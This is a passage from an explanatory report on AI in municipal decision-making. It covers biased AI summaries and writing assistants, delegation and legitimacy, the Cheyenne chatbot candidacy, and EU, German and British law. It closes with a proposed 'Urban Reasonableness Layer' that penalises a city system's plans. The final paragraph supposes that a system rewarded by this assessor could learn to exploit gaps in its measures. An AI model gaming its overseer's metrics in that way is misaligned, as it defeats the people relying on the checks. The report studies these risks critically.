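This limits how much a briefing can influence a council. The persuasion model assumed that councillors revise their beliefs correctly whenever they see new evidence, but a councillor who has always opposed road widening may not. This also counts against the idea that a city can protect its councillors from a slanted briefing by giving them more to read.

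A briefing could still settle a vote even if most of the council would vote the same way whatever they read. Suppose that on a council of 21, nine members have already decided to vote for a scheme and nine against it. The briefing would then decide the outcome if it swayed two of the remaining three.

### Summaries of what the public wrote

*Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) tested how well 18 language models summarise large numbers of public comments. The researchers collected 3,000 written opinions from people in the United States, 300 on each of ten questions about topics such as tipping and online identity. They had some of the models summarise the opinions, and another 4,500 people judged these summaries. The researchers then trained a small model on those judgements to score summaries from all 18 models.

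To study minority views, they collected 1,000 new opinions on tariffs and 1,000 on how AI changes people's lives. They asked each participant whether their opinion differed from that of most people in the country. All the models represented the views of those who answered yes less well than everybody else's. On a scale from 0 to 1, the gap was as large as 0.08 for tariffs and about 0.02 for AI.

The gap of 0.08 equals about 0.6 of a point on the five-point scale that the human judges used, and it is larger than the 0.07 difference between the overall scores of the best and worst models. When the researchers split the opinions into random groups of unequal size instead, the gap almost disappeared, so the size of the minority group alone doesn't explain the result.

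The researchers also used a program to pick out opinions that were unlike the others, whether or not their writers considered themselves a minority. The summaries represented these opinions less well too, but they came from largely different people than the self-described minority. People in that minority were often hesitant, and some wrote that they weren't sure, while the program picked out unusual points, such as the view that tariffs help to restart conversations about race. A city using such a summary could therefore miss both the resident who is unsure how to object and the wheelchair user who raises a problem nobody else has noticed.

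There are several reasons not to apply these numbers directly to a city. The participants came from an online panel and answered national questions, with no local plan in front of them. The models date from 2025, and newer ones may do better. The scoring model's ranking of five models matched the human ranking least well on representativeness, the quality at issue here. Language models wrote all the summaries, so the test can't show whether a planning officer would have treated minority views any better.

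Some tools use AI to add views instead of summarizing them. *The Empty Chair* (2025) tested a system that suggests perspectives missing from a discussion. The students who tried it strongly agreed that it helped start further discussion of those perspectives, although one found its questions too general. The system also raised worries that it could misrepresent absent groups or give the false impression that they had taken part.

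*DOCKET* (2026) gives a reason to take those worries seriously. It compares AI-generated comments on proposed American federal rules with the comments people sent in. The human comments covered a wide range of concerns, with companies writing mostly about costs, law firms about legal authority and unions about safety. In the AI comments, 60 per cent of claims were about procedure, compared with 16 per cent in the human comments, and only 0.8 per cent of the AI claims drew on experience. One suggested explanation is that the formal language of such consultations restricts what a model writes. Comments on a neighbourhood plan are usually less formal, so the gap there might be smaller. But the result is a warning for any city considering simulating its residents, as Zheng and colleagues propose for planning, because simulated bus passengers may leave out the experiences that lead real passengers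 to comment.

*AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes* (2025) gives evidence that a slanted summary changes readers' minds. In its randomised experiment, 2,004 people saw mock pages of search results about disputed issues. Those who saw an AI summary moved towards its position in their attitudes, intended behaviour and policy support, compared with those who saw none. Placing the summary at the top of the page instead of the middle had a stronger effect on attitudes, but not on intentions or policy support.

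Council papers also tend to begin with a summary. But councillors know more about their city than most people know about a topic they search for, and they hear from colleagues, officers and constituents before they vote. The experiment makes it plausible that an AI summary would sway some of them, but does not show by how much.

### Writing assistants and the people who draft the advice

An official may also adopt an AI system's opinion while writing with its help. *Writing with AI help can shift your opinions* (Waldron, 2023) describes an experiment by Maurice Jakesch in which more than 1,500 people wrote a paragraph on whether social media is good for society. Some had an AI assistant that suggested how to continue their sentences and was biased for or against social media. They were twice as likely as people writing without AI to write a paragraph agreeing with the assistant, and significantly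 more likely to report holding that opinion.

Sterling Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and others extended this work in *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues* (2026). In two experiments, 2,582 people wrote about social issues with a biased assistant, and a survey afterwards found that their attitudes had moved towards the assistant's position. Warning people about the bias, before or after they wrote, did not reduce the shift. This is discouraging for cities, because a warning in staff guidance is the cheapest precaution they could take.

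*Reactive Writers* (2026) examines how the shift happens. Writers often responded to the assistant's suggestions before working out their own ideas, then developed what it had suggested. They didn't notice its influence and felt in control of the text. The researchers gave their assistant a strong opinion to make the process easier to see, so the size of the effect in such experiments is probably a poor guide to ordinary office software. But an assistant without an obvious opinion still has to suggest one argument or example before another.

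In these experiments, people wrote about broad social questions and had no professional duty to be impartial. An officer who has worked on roads for twenty years may be harder to influence about Mill Road than a member of the public is about social media. The difference could be much smaller on a subject the officer doesn't know well, such as the effect of noise on children's sleep.

If officers respond in the same way, the bias could affect a council that never uses AI. A councillor might question a program's recommendation but accept the same argument from an officer who sincerely believes it. The officer, unaware of the bias, could not warn anyone. A city that records officials' first judgements, to see whether they later defer to a system's advice, should therefore do so before anyone uses the writing assistant.

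## Whether a city may hand decisions to a system

A city might do better to hand some decisions to software openly, because residents can't challenge an influence they haven't noticed. Whether it may do so is partly a question of law and partly one of legitimacy, meaning whether people have good reason to accept a decision they dislike.

### The case for delegation

Speed is the simplest argument for delegation. Shenzhen's automatic approvals take seconds, while a family waiting for a benefit goes without it for the weeks an office takes to decide.

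Consistency may matter more, because officials can treat similar cases very differently. *Refugee Roulette*, a 2007 study by Jaya Ramji-Nogales, Andrew Schoenholtz and Philip Schrag of American asylum decisions, found that a Colombian applicant in Miami had a 5 per cent chance of success before one judge and 88 per cent before another in the same building. City officers who handle permits and housing also have discretion. A scoring program gives the same file the same answer whoever is on duty, although a language model may give different answers.

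But a program can also repeat the same mistake, so consistency counts in its favour only once somebody has checked its results. Between 2013 and 2015, Michigan's unemployment agency used a system called MiDAS to accuse claimants of fraud without human review. When the state rechecked about 22,000 of these cases, it found no fraud in 93 per cent.

The legal scholars Cary Coglianese and David Lehr argued in *Regulating by Robot* (2017) that existing law allows American federal agencies to let machine-learning systems make many decisions. Congress may hand power to an agency only if it provides an "intelligible principle" to guide the agency. They point out that a learning algorithm needs a mathematical objective, which is more explicit than most instructions to agencies. Courts also worry that private parties will use public power for their own benefit, but an algorithm has no interests of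 its own.

American courts decide whether a procedure is fair by weighing how much the person could lose, how far another safeguard would reduce mistakes, and what that safeguard would cost. Suppose officials wrongly refuse 20 of every 1,000 housing applicants, and a hearing in every case would cut this to 15 at $200 per case. Preventing each mistake would cost $40,000, which might be too much for a parking permit but not for a family's home. If a computer program wrongly refused only 12 of every 1,000 applicants without hearings, the test would tend to favour the program.

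The argument about the intelligible principle assumes that officials write the objective. It fails for a system that sets its own goals, and it is weak if officials never examined the supplier's default weights. American cities also get their powers from state law, and some state courts are stricter about delegation than federal courts.

### Decisions that people cannot follow

The philosopher John Danaher calls rule by algorithm "algocracy". In *The Threat of Algocracy* (2016), he accepts that algorithms might produce better results, but argues that the people affected by public decisions also need to be able to take part in them and understand them. He models this argument on David Estlund's case against rule by experts, which is that knowing best doesn't by itself give anyone the right to govern. Danaher doubts that societies can either keep such systems out of public decisions or adapt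 to them without losing other things they value.

If an officer refuses a permit, the resident can ask which rule the plan broke and argue that it complied. If a model made the decision by weighing 400 features together, the resident might learn only that the plan scored 0.48 and needed 0.5.

In a 2019 article on transparency, Coglianese and Lehr made a good case that an agency can often meet its legal duty to give adequate reasons by explaining what objective it chose, what data it used and how it tested the results. Officials' minds are opaque too, and the reasons they write down may not be their real ones.

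This reply works better for a policy than for an individual case. Houston's school district rated teachers with a company's secret formula, and teachers who risked dismissal could not check their scores. In 2017 a federal judge let their due process claim proceed, and the district later settled. Knowing the formula's purpose would not have helped a teacher whose pupils' marks had been entered wrongly.

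Danaher's objection is much weaker against simple programs. New York can explain every step of its school-matching procedure, and a parent can check whether the city applied it correctly.

### Planning problems without a neutral answer

Horst Rittel and Melvin Webber argued in *Dilemmas in a General Theory of Planning* (1973) that planning problems are "wicked", unlike a "tame" problem such as a chess puzzle, where everybody can agree on what counts as a solution. How people describe a wicked problem points to an answer. If they describe the trouble on Mill Road as congestion, the city might add lanes, but if they say people live too far from work, the city might build homes. People with different interests will also disagree about whether a solution is good, and a city can't easily remove a road after trying it out.

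On this view, whoever writes a planning program's objective has already decided much of what people disagree about. Rittel and Webber preferred to treat planning as an argument in which the participants gradually work out what the problem is. A program could contribute to that argument but could not settle it by scoring plans.

Councils have no neutral solutions either, as a defender of delegation can point out. But a council vote doesn't need to be neutral to be legitimate, because the losing side had a chance to persuade the others and will have another at the next election. If a program chose the trade-off itself, the losing side would have neither chance unless the council kept the power to reopen the question.

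Many city decisions are also tame once the council has set the policy. For example, a program could reasonably decide whether a fence is under two metres high, because that only takes measurement. But deciding whether to allow a taller one beside a historic church may involve the same disagreements as the original policy.

### Someone who has to answer

Accountability, as Mark Bovens defines it, requires somebody to explain their conduct to others who can ask questions, pass judgement and impose consequences. A program can supply a record of what it did, and some programs can answer questions about it. But unless the consequences fall on a person or an organisation, all they can do is change the program.

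A minister already answers for thousands of decisions made by strangers, so the head of a housing office could answer for a program's decisions in the same way. This works if that person can inspect the results, change the settings and switch the program off. If only the supplier can do these things, the head of the office will take the blame for faults they can't correct.

### The Cheyenne candidacy

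In 2024 Victor Miller, a library worker, ran for mayor of Cheyenne, Wyoming, a city of almost 65,000 people, and promised to let a chatbot govern it. He had built the chatbot, VIC (Virtual Integrated Citizen), on OpenAI's GPT-4. According to NewsNation's *AI chatbot on Wyoming ballot loses mayoral election*, VIC would sign or veto legislation and make the political decisions, while Miller attended events as its "meat avatar". StateScoop's *Cheyenne, Wyoming, elects human mayor* adds that Miller would sign the paperwork needed to make policies official. Miller argued that AI could free public office from human bias and self-interest (Thier, 2024, *The rise and fall of America's AI mayoral candidate*).

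The county clerk ruled out VIC as a candidate. Lee (2024), in *Statement on Laramie County ballot and Cheyenne mayoral candidate Victor Miller*, explained that only qualified electors can run in Wyoming and that VIC was not a registered voter. Miller appeared on the ballot under his own name and won 327 of 11,036 votes, or 3 per cent.

If Miller had won, he would have formally held the mayor's authority, but VIC would have had the real authority for as long as he kept his promise. Voters would at least have known about the arrangement, whereas residents don't know when a works department quietly funds whatever a ranking puts first. Voters have also elected go-betweens before. In 2002 the Swedish municipality of Vallentuna elected a councillor from Demoex, a party that promised to follow the results of online polls, but that councillor took direction from residents rather than from an AI system.

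It is less clear what Cheyenne's voters would have been consenting to. OpenAI shut down VIC in June 2024 because its terms did not allow political campaigning, and Miller rebuilt the chatbot on the same service. If the shutdown had come after the election, an unelected company would have removed the city's decision-maker. OpenAI could also have changed VIC's decisions through an update. When Thier asked about VIC's politics, Miller called it a mainstream OpenAI model and said such models tended to lean a little left.

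A majority can elect someone to make decisions, but it can't waive another resident's right to a fair procedure. A bar owner who lost a licence would still be entitled to whatever hearing and reasons the law required, even if every other voter had chosen VIC.

Voters' consent would carry more weight if it covered a fixed version of a system and a specific list of decisions, and if voters or the council could withdraw it before the next election. Even then, consent would not be enough unless individuals could contest the system's decisions and a person had to answer for them.

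### When a score is itself a decision

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal effects on them or affects them in a similarly significant way. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, if a law authorises it with suitable safeguards, or if the person has explicitly consented. A city will usually have to rely on such a law, because consent given to a public authority is unlikely to count as freely given under the GDPR.

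In December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on the score when deciding whether to enter into a contract. In the case, a lender had refused somebody a loan after receiving a poor score from SCHUFA, a German credit agency. Until this ruling, a company that supplied scores could argue that somebody else made the decision.

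The court was concerned about a gap in protection. If only the lender's refusal counted as a decision, SCHUFA could avoid Article 22 by saying that it had merely prepared one. The applicant would then have to ask for an explanation from the lender, which might not know how SCHUFA had calculated the score.

The judgment was about a private contract, but the same reasoning could apply to a housing office that buys risk scores for tenants. The court did not say how often an office must follow a score before it counts as drawing strongly on it. A high rate of agreement would not prove that the office relies on the score, so lawyers will need the kind of evidence that planted errors or recorded first judgements can provide.

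In February 2025 the court added a right that partly answers Danaher. In a case involving the credit firm Dun & Bradstreet, it held that a person can require an explanation of the procedure and principles that actually produced an automated result, and that handing over a complex formula isn't enough.

### Discretion in Germany and human involvement in Britain

Since 2017, section 35a of Germany's federal Administrative Procedure Act has allowed an authority to issue an administrative act entirely by automatic means only if a legal provision permits it and the authority has neither discretion nor a margin of judgement. German city offices mostly work under state procedural laws, which often contain a similar rule.

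Suppose the law entitles anyone who lives on a street and owns a car to a parking permit. A program can issue the permit if a legal provision allows it to. But if the law says the city "may" make an exception for a carer who lives elsewhere, an official has to decide, because "may" gives the city discretion.

This rule keeps a program from exercising judgement on the kind of question that Rittel and Webber thought had no neutral answer. But it applies only to fully automated acts. If an official signs every recommendation without reading it, section 35a may not apply, even though the program is in effect making the decisions.

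British law deals more directly with human approval that is only a formality. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 treats a decision as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in making it. Anyone applying this test must consider, among other things, how far the decision relies on profiling, the use of personal data to evaluate someone. Ministers can make regulations about what counts as meaningful involvement. The Act's rules on automated decisions took effect in February 2026.

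The same act made automated decisions easier to use. Britain had inherited the EU's general restriction, but now keeps a comparable one only for decisions that use especially sensitive data, such as health or ethnicity. Other significant decisions can be fully automated if the organisation tells people about them and lets them make representations, have a human intervene and contest the result. A British council therefore has less to gain than before from claiming that a person was involved.

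Older public law still limits what a British council can automate. In the *British Oxygen* case of 1970, the House of Lords held that an authority with discretion may adopt a general policy but must listen to anyone with something new to say. A program that accepted only a fixed set of answers could breach this principle if nobody considered what an applicant wanted to add.

### The EU AI Act in December 2026

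The EU AI Act of 2024 regulates AI systems according to their risk, including some that make no decisions about individuals. Its high-risk uses include safety components in the operation of road traffic. Failure of these components could endanger people's lives and health, according to the European Commission's *AI Act*. AI that public authorities use to assess who is eligible for essential benefits and services is also high-risk.

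*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), adopted on 8 July, narrowed what counts as a safety component. The definition now excludes systems used solely to improve performance or service efficiency in ways unrelated to safety, but it includes any system whose failure would endanger health and safety.

Whether an adaptive traffic signal's software counts as a safety component therefore depends on how the signal is engineered. Suppose an AI program can only lengthen or shorten a green light within safe limits, and separate equipment prevents two conflicting greens. If the program failed, drivers might wait longer but would probably not crash, so the city could argue that the program was not a safety component. If the program had to prevent the conflicting greens, its failure could kill someone. Many older controllers may fall outside the act because it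 excludes software that only carries out rules written entirely by people.

Article 14 requires designers of high-risk systems to make human oversight possible. The people assigned to a system must be able to understand its limits, remain aware of automation bias, disregard its output and stop it. The public body using the system must choose people with the necessary competence, training and authority. These conditions are sensible, but they don't require the city to show that oversight catches errors, as Green wanted governments to do first.

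Public bodies also have weaker duties to the public when they use AI to manage traffic than when they use it to assess benefits. Before using a high-risk system to assess benefits, a public body must examine the system's effects on fundamental rights. It must also explain the system's role in a decision to people significantly affected by it, if they ask. Neither duty applies to road traffic, even though giving cars priority over pedestrians affects everyone who crosses the road.

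The main high-risk rules have not yet started to apply:

| Rules | Original start date | Start date after the 2026 changes |
|---|---|---|
| First bans, including harmful manipulation | 2 February 2025 | Unchanged |
| High-risk uses such as road traffic and benefits, including human oversight | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

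The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, reports that the standards bodies missed two deadlines and that only one of the expected technical standards for high-risk AI was out by that month. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, argues that the changes were "more cosmetic than real" and mainly gave Brussels more time. Raposo thinks the act regulates too much, but someone worried about city systems might object to the same delay because it leaves residents unprotected for longer.

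Suppliers can also keep selling a high-risk system that is already on the market when the rules start, without making it comply, as long as its design doesn't change significantly. The 2024 text required systems intended for public authorities to comply by August 2030 even if their design stayed the same. A city could therefore buy a system in 2027 and run it for some time before the rules applied.

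The amendments leave the GDPR in force and do not include the rewording of Article 22 that the Commission proposed in a separate bill in November 2025. For now, data protection law protects residents from automated refusals more than the AI Act does.

### Whether the rules reach systems that only select and frame

Article 6(3) of the AI Act exempts some systems that would otherwise be high-risk. To qualify, a system must pose no significant risk of harm, for example because it doesn't materially influence the outcome of a decision, and must do certain limited kinds of work, such as preparatory tasks like indexing files or translating documents. A system that profiles people never qualifies.

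Suppose a housing office uses three programs. One translates an applicant's letters and could probably qualify as preparatory. Another scores the applicant's reliability, which is profiling, so it stays high-risk. The third summarizes a 60-page file in one page for the officer. It gives no score, but if the summary omits a doctor's letter about damp, that omission may determine the outcome.

The exemption for preparatory tasks rests on the assumption that they have little effect on the assessment that follows. The research on selection and framing gives reason to doubt this. A regulator could still find that the summary program materially influences outcomes, but the supplier judges this first. The European Union kept the duties to document that judgment and register the exempt system, though it simplified registration in 2026. Authorities can ask to see the documentation, so an overly generous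 claim to the exemption at least leaves a record.

The SCHUFA judgment may cover some summaries too. A line such as "high risk of arrears" works much like a score, and an officer could draw strongly on it. If a summary omits facts but states no such conclusion, the officer has no result to draw on, so an applicant would struggle to show that producing the summary was a decision.

The briefing on widening Mill Road falls almost entirely outside these rules. Article 22 protects individuals from decisions about them, while the council is deciding about a road. The AI Act's high-risk list doesn't include briefing councillors on planning, and it covers AI intended to influence how people vote only in elections and referendums. The Act's ban on manipulation could in theory apply to a tool designed to deceive councillors, but only if it seriously distorted their decision and caused significant harm.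 A selective summary in which every sentence is true would be hard to bring under that ban.

Some older planning law is more relevant to the problem. In a 2017 case about Tonbridge and Malling council, the English Court of Appeal restated that an officer's report can invalidate a planning decision only if it materially misled councillors on a point that mattered and nobody corrected it before the vote. A 2001 EU directive requires authorities to explain, for many town and transport plans, why they selected the alternatives they assessed. If widening Mill Road were part of such a plan, residents could ask why the authority had not examined a bus lane.

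These rules apply whether a person or a program wrote the report, so no one has to argue about what counts as AI. But someone still has to notice the omission and be able to afford a challenge.

### Matching safeguards to failures

A city may adopt AI before working out what it needs. In early November 2026 the United Nations published guidance on this problem, the *Toolbox for People-Centred Smart Cities in the AI Era*. Gibson (2026), in *New UN guide keeps people in charge of AI in smart cities*, sets out its four core rules:

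- Start with the city's problem instead of the technology.
- Keep public decisions under meaningful human control.
- Use stronger safeguards where a system could have a greater impact.
- Recognise that deciding not to use AI can be a responsible outcome.

The last rule is useful because a review process otherwise tends to assume that the project will go ahead with a few more safeguards.

*UN smart city AI toolbox puts people in charge of public decisions* (MoveTheNeedle.news, 2026) describes a "traffic light" system that applies light safeguards to drafting and transcription, and much heavier ones to housing and benefits. For housing and benefits, the toolbox recommends independent reviews and consultation with the groups affected. This is a reasonable way to use limited staff time, but a program that drafts a council briefing can leave out a bus lane. A city should therefore classify a drafting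 tool by the decision its text will inform.

The toolbox is non-binding guidance, and nobody yet knows how well it works. According to U4SSC's *Working Group 8 on Guiding Principles and Frameworks for People-Centred Smart Cities*, Málaga, Dubai and Baghdad are the first pilot cities, and the UN agencies are inviting other cities to apply the guidelines in 2027.

Public registers help when residents don't know that a system is involved. Helsinki's register, which includes chatbots for parking and rental housing, describes each system's purpose and identifies who oversees it. According to MoveTheNeedle.news, the city also said in October 2026 that its services must disclose AI use that affects the service people receive or the handling of their case. A register gives residents a starting point for questions, but it will not reveal undue influence unless the city also records how staff use each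 system's output.

An appeals process can correct a wrong decision only if the person affected appeals. Suppose a program wrongly refuses housing to 200 families, a quarter of them appeal, and the panel corrects four out of five of the errors it sees. That would still leave 160 families without the homes they should have received. In Michigan, MiDAS sent questions to online accounts that many people no longer checked, then treated a failure to reply as a reason to find fraud. A city that relies on appeals should also recheck a random sample of uncontested refusals. Offering human contact and non-digital channels, as the toolbox advises, would make it easier to appeal.

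When a council depends on one briefing, an independent source can reveal a slanted forecast or a missing option. New York City's charter guarantees its Independent Budget Office funding equal to at least 10 per cent of what the mayor's budget office receives, which makes it harder for a mayor to punish unwelcome analysis. A smaller city could pay a university or a neighbouring council to review a few major schemes each year. The reviewers would need to choose their own data and questions and should not rely on the model that wrote the briefing.

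Logs of what a system left out are useful when the information existed but never reached the decision-maker. For Mill Road, a log could show that the program had found the wheelchair users' comments and dropped them, and could list the options it had scored and rejected. But the log would have no entry for a bus lane that nobody had asked the program to consider, so the council would also need a standing list of options that every transport briefing must either assess or give a reason for omitting. Few councillors will read a full log, and a short list of the largest exclusions could itself be selective, so an auditor should be able to search the full log.

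A system can also meet its objective by placing an unfair burden on one group. This is the failure that Mushkani wants the Urban Reasonableness Layer to catch. The proposed layer would sit between a city system and its actions, and work in four stages:

1. It turns a request and sensor data into a structured description of what the system intends to do.
2. It finds the relevant bylaws, legal precedents and standards that residents have set.
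3. An assessor module tests the plan against those standards and issues a penalty if the plan falls short.
4. The penalty changes the system's reward, so that the system learns to propose different plans.

Residents would set the standards over several months of public deliberation. If a flood-response system proposed sending traffic through disadvantaged neighbourhoods, the layer would flag the unequal burden, and the system would revise the plan until it met the equity measures.

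The idea comes from the "reasonable person" standard in negligence law, which courts use to judge whether somebody took enough care. In a 1947 American case that Mushkani cites, Judge Learned Hand expressed one version of the standard in algebra. A person is negligent for failing to take a precaution if its burden, B, is less than the probability of harm, P, multiplied by the size of the loss, L.

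Suppose flood barriers for a street would cost €40,000, and there is a 2 per cent chance of a flood that would cause €3 million of damage. The expected loss is 0.02 × €3 million, or €60,000, which is more than the barriers cost, so the city should put them up. On another street, where homes are worth half as much and a flood would cause €1.5 million of damage, the expected loss is only €30,000, so the formula doesn't require barriers. This calculation is easy to automate, but counting only property damage would protect richer streets first. Residents would have to decide what else to count as a loss, which is why Mushkani includes public deliberation in the design.

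However, residents may not agree on a standard. Mushkani's (2026) thesis, *The urban right to AI*, reports a workshop in which Montreal residents compared street images from an image model tuned to local preferences with images from the original model. Of 2,100 judgements, 700 favoured the tuned model, 300 favoured the original and 1,100 were neutral. Mushkani treats this uncertainty as something for a city to govern instead of forcing it into a single score, and proposes logs that preserve disagreement. An assessor module would still need a threshold for issuing penalties.

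The Urban Reasonableness Layer is still a proposal, and Mushkani reports no trial of it. Mushkani acknowledges that participation may be unrepresentative, non-experts may struggle to set technical thresholds, and someone could manipulate the system. A system rewarded for satisfying the assessor may also learn to exploit gaps in the assessor's measures. Mushkani suggests a pilot in one area, such as traffic routing. Such a pilot would need to measure the extra traffic on each street independently, because the assessor's scores could improve while the same neighbourhoods continued to receive the extra traffic.
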